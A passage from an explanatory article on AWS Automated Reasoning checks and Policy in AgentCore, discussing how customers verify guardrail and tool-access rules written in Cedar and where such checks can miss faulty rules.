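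This asks people for the kind of judgment they seem to be best at, except in the last step, where they have to read rules again. But the scenarios can only use the policy's variables. For example, if damaged goods should get a longer refund period but the policy has no variable for damage, no scenario will mention damage.

A correct policy can also fail when a language model translates a user's question into the wrong variables. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* therefore recommends testing the translation separately, with sample questions and answers.

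The other tool, Policy in AgentCore, controls which tools an agent can use. It intercepts each request and allows or blocks it according to rules in Cedar, the policy language that AutoCedar also uses. Customers can describe a rule in plain English. According to AWS, the service then drafts Cedar policies, checks them against the descriptions of the available tools, and uses automated reasoning to flag policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. These warnings can catch a rule that allows everything, but they are less likely to catch a refund limit of $2,000 that should have been $200, because both limits make sense as rules.

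Little has been published about how well customers check rules. AWS advertised accuracy of up to 99% when it announced Automated Reasoning checks, but that figure measures how accurately a model's answers are validated, not how well people find faults in rules. In *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026), AWS introduced ways to improve policies with less manual work, including one that uses tests the customer has already written. It also acknowledged that the results depend on how well the policy is defined. AWS doesn't appear to have published how often customers reject or approve a scenario that exposes a faulty rule.
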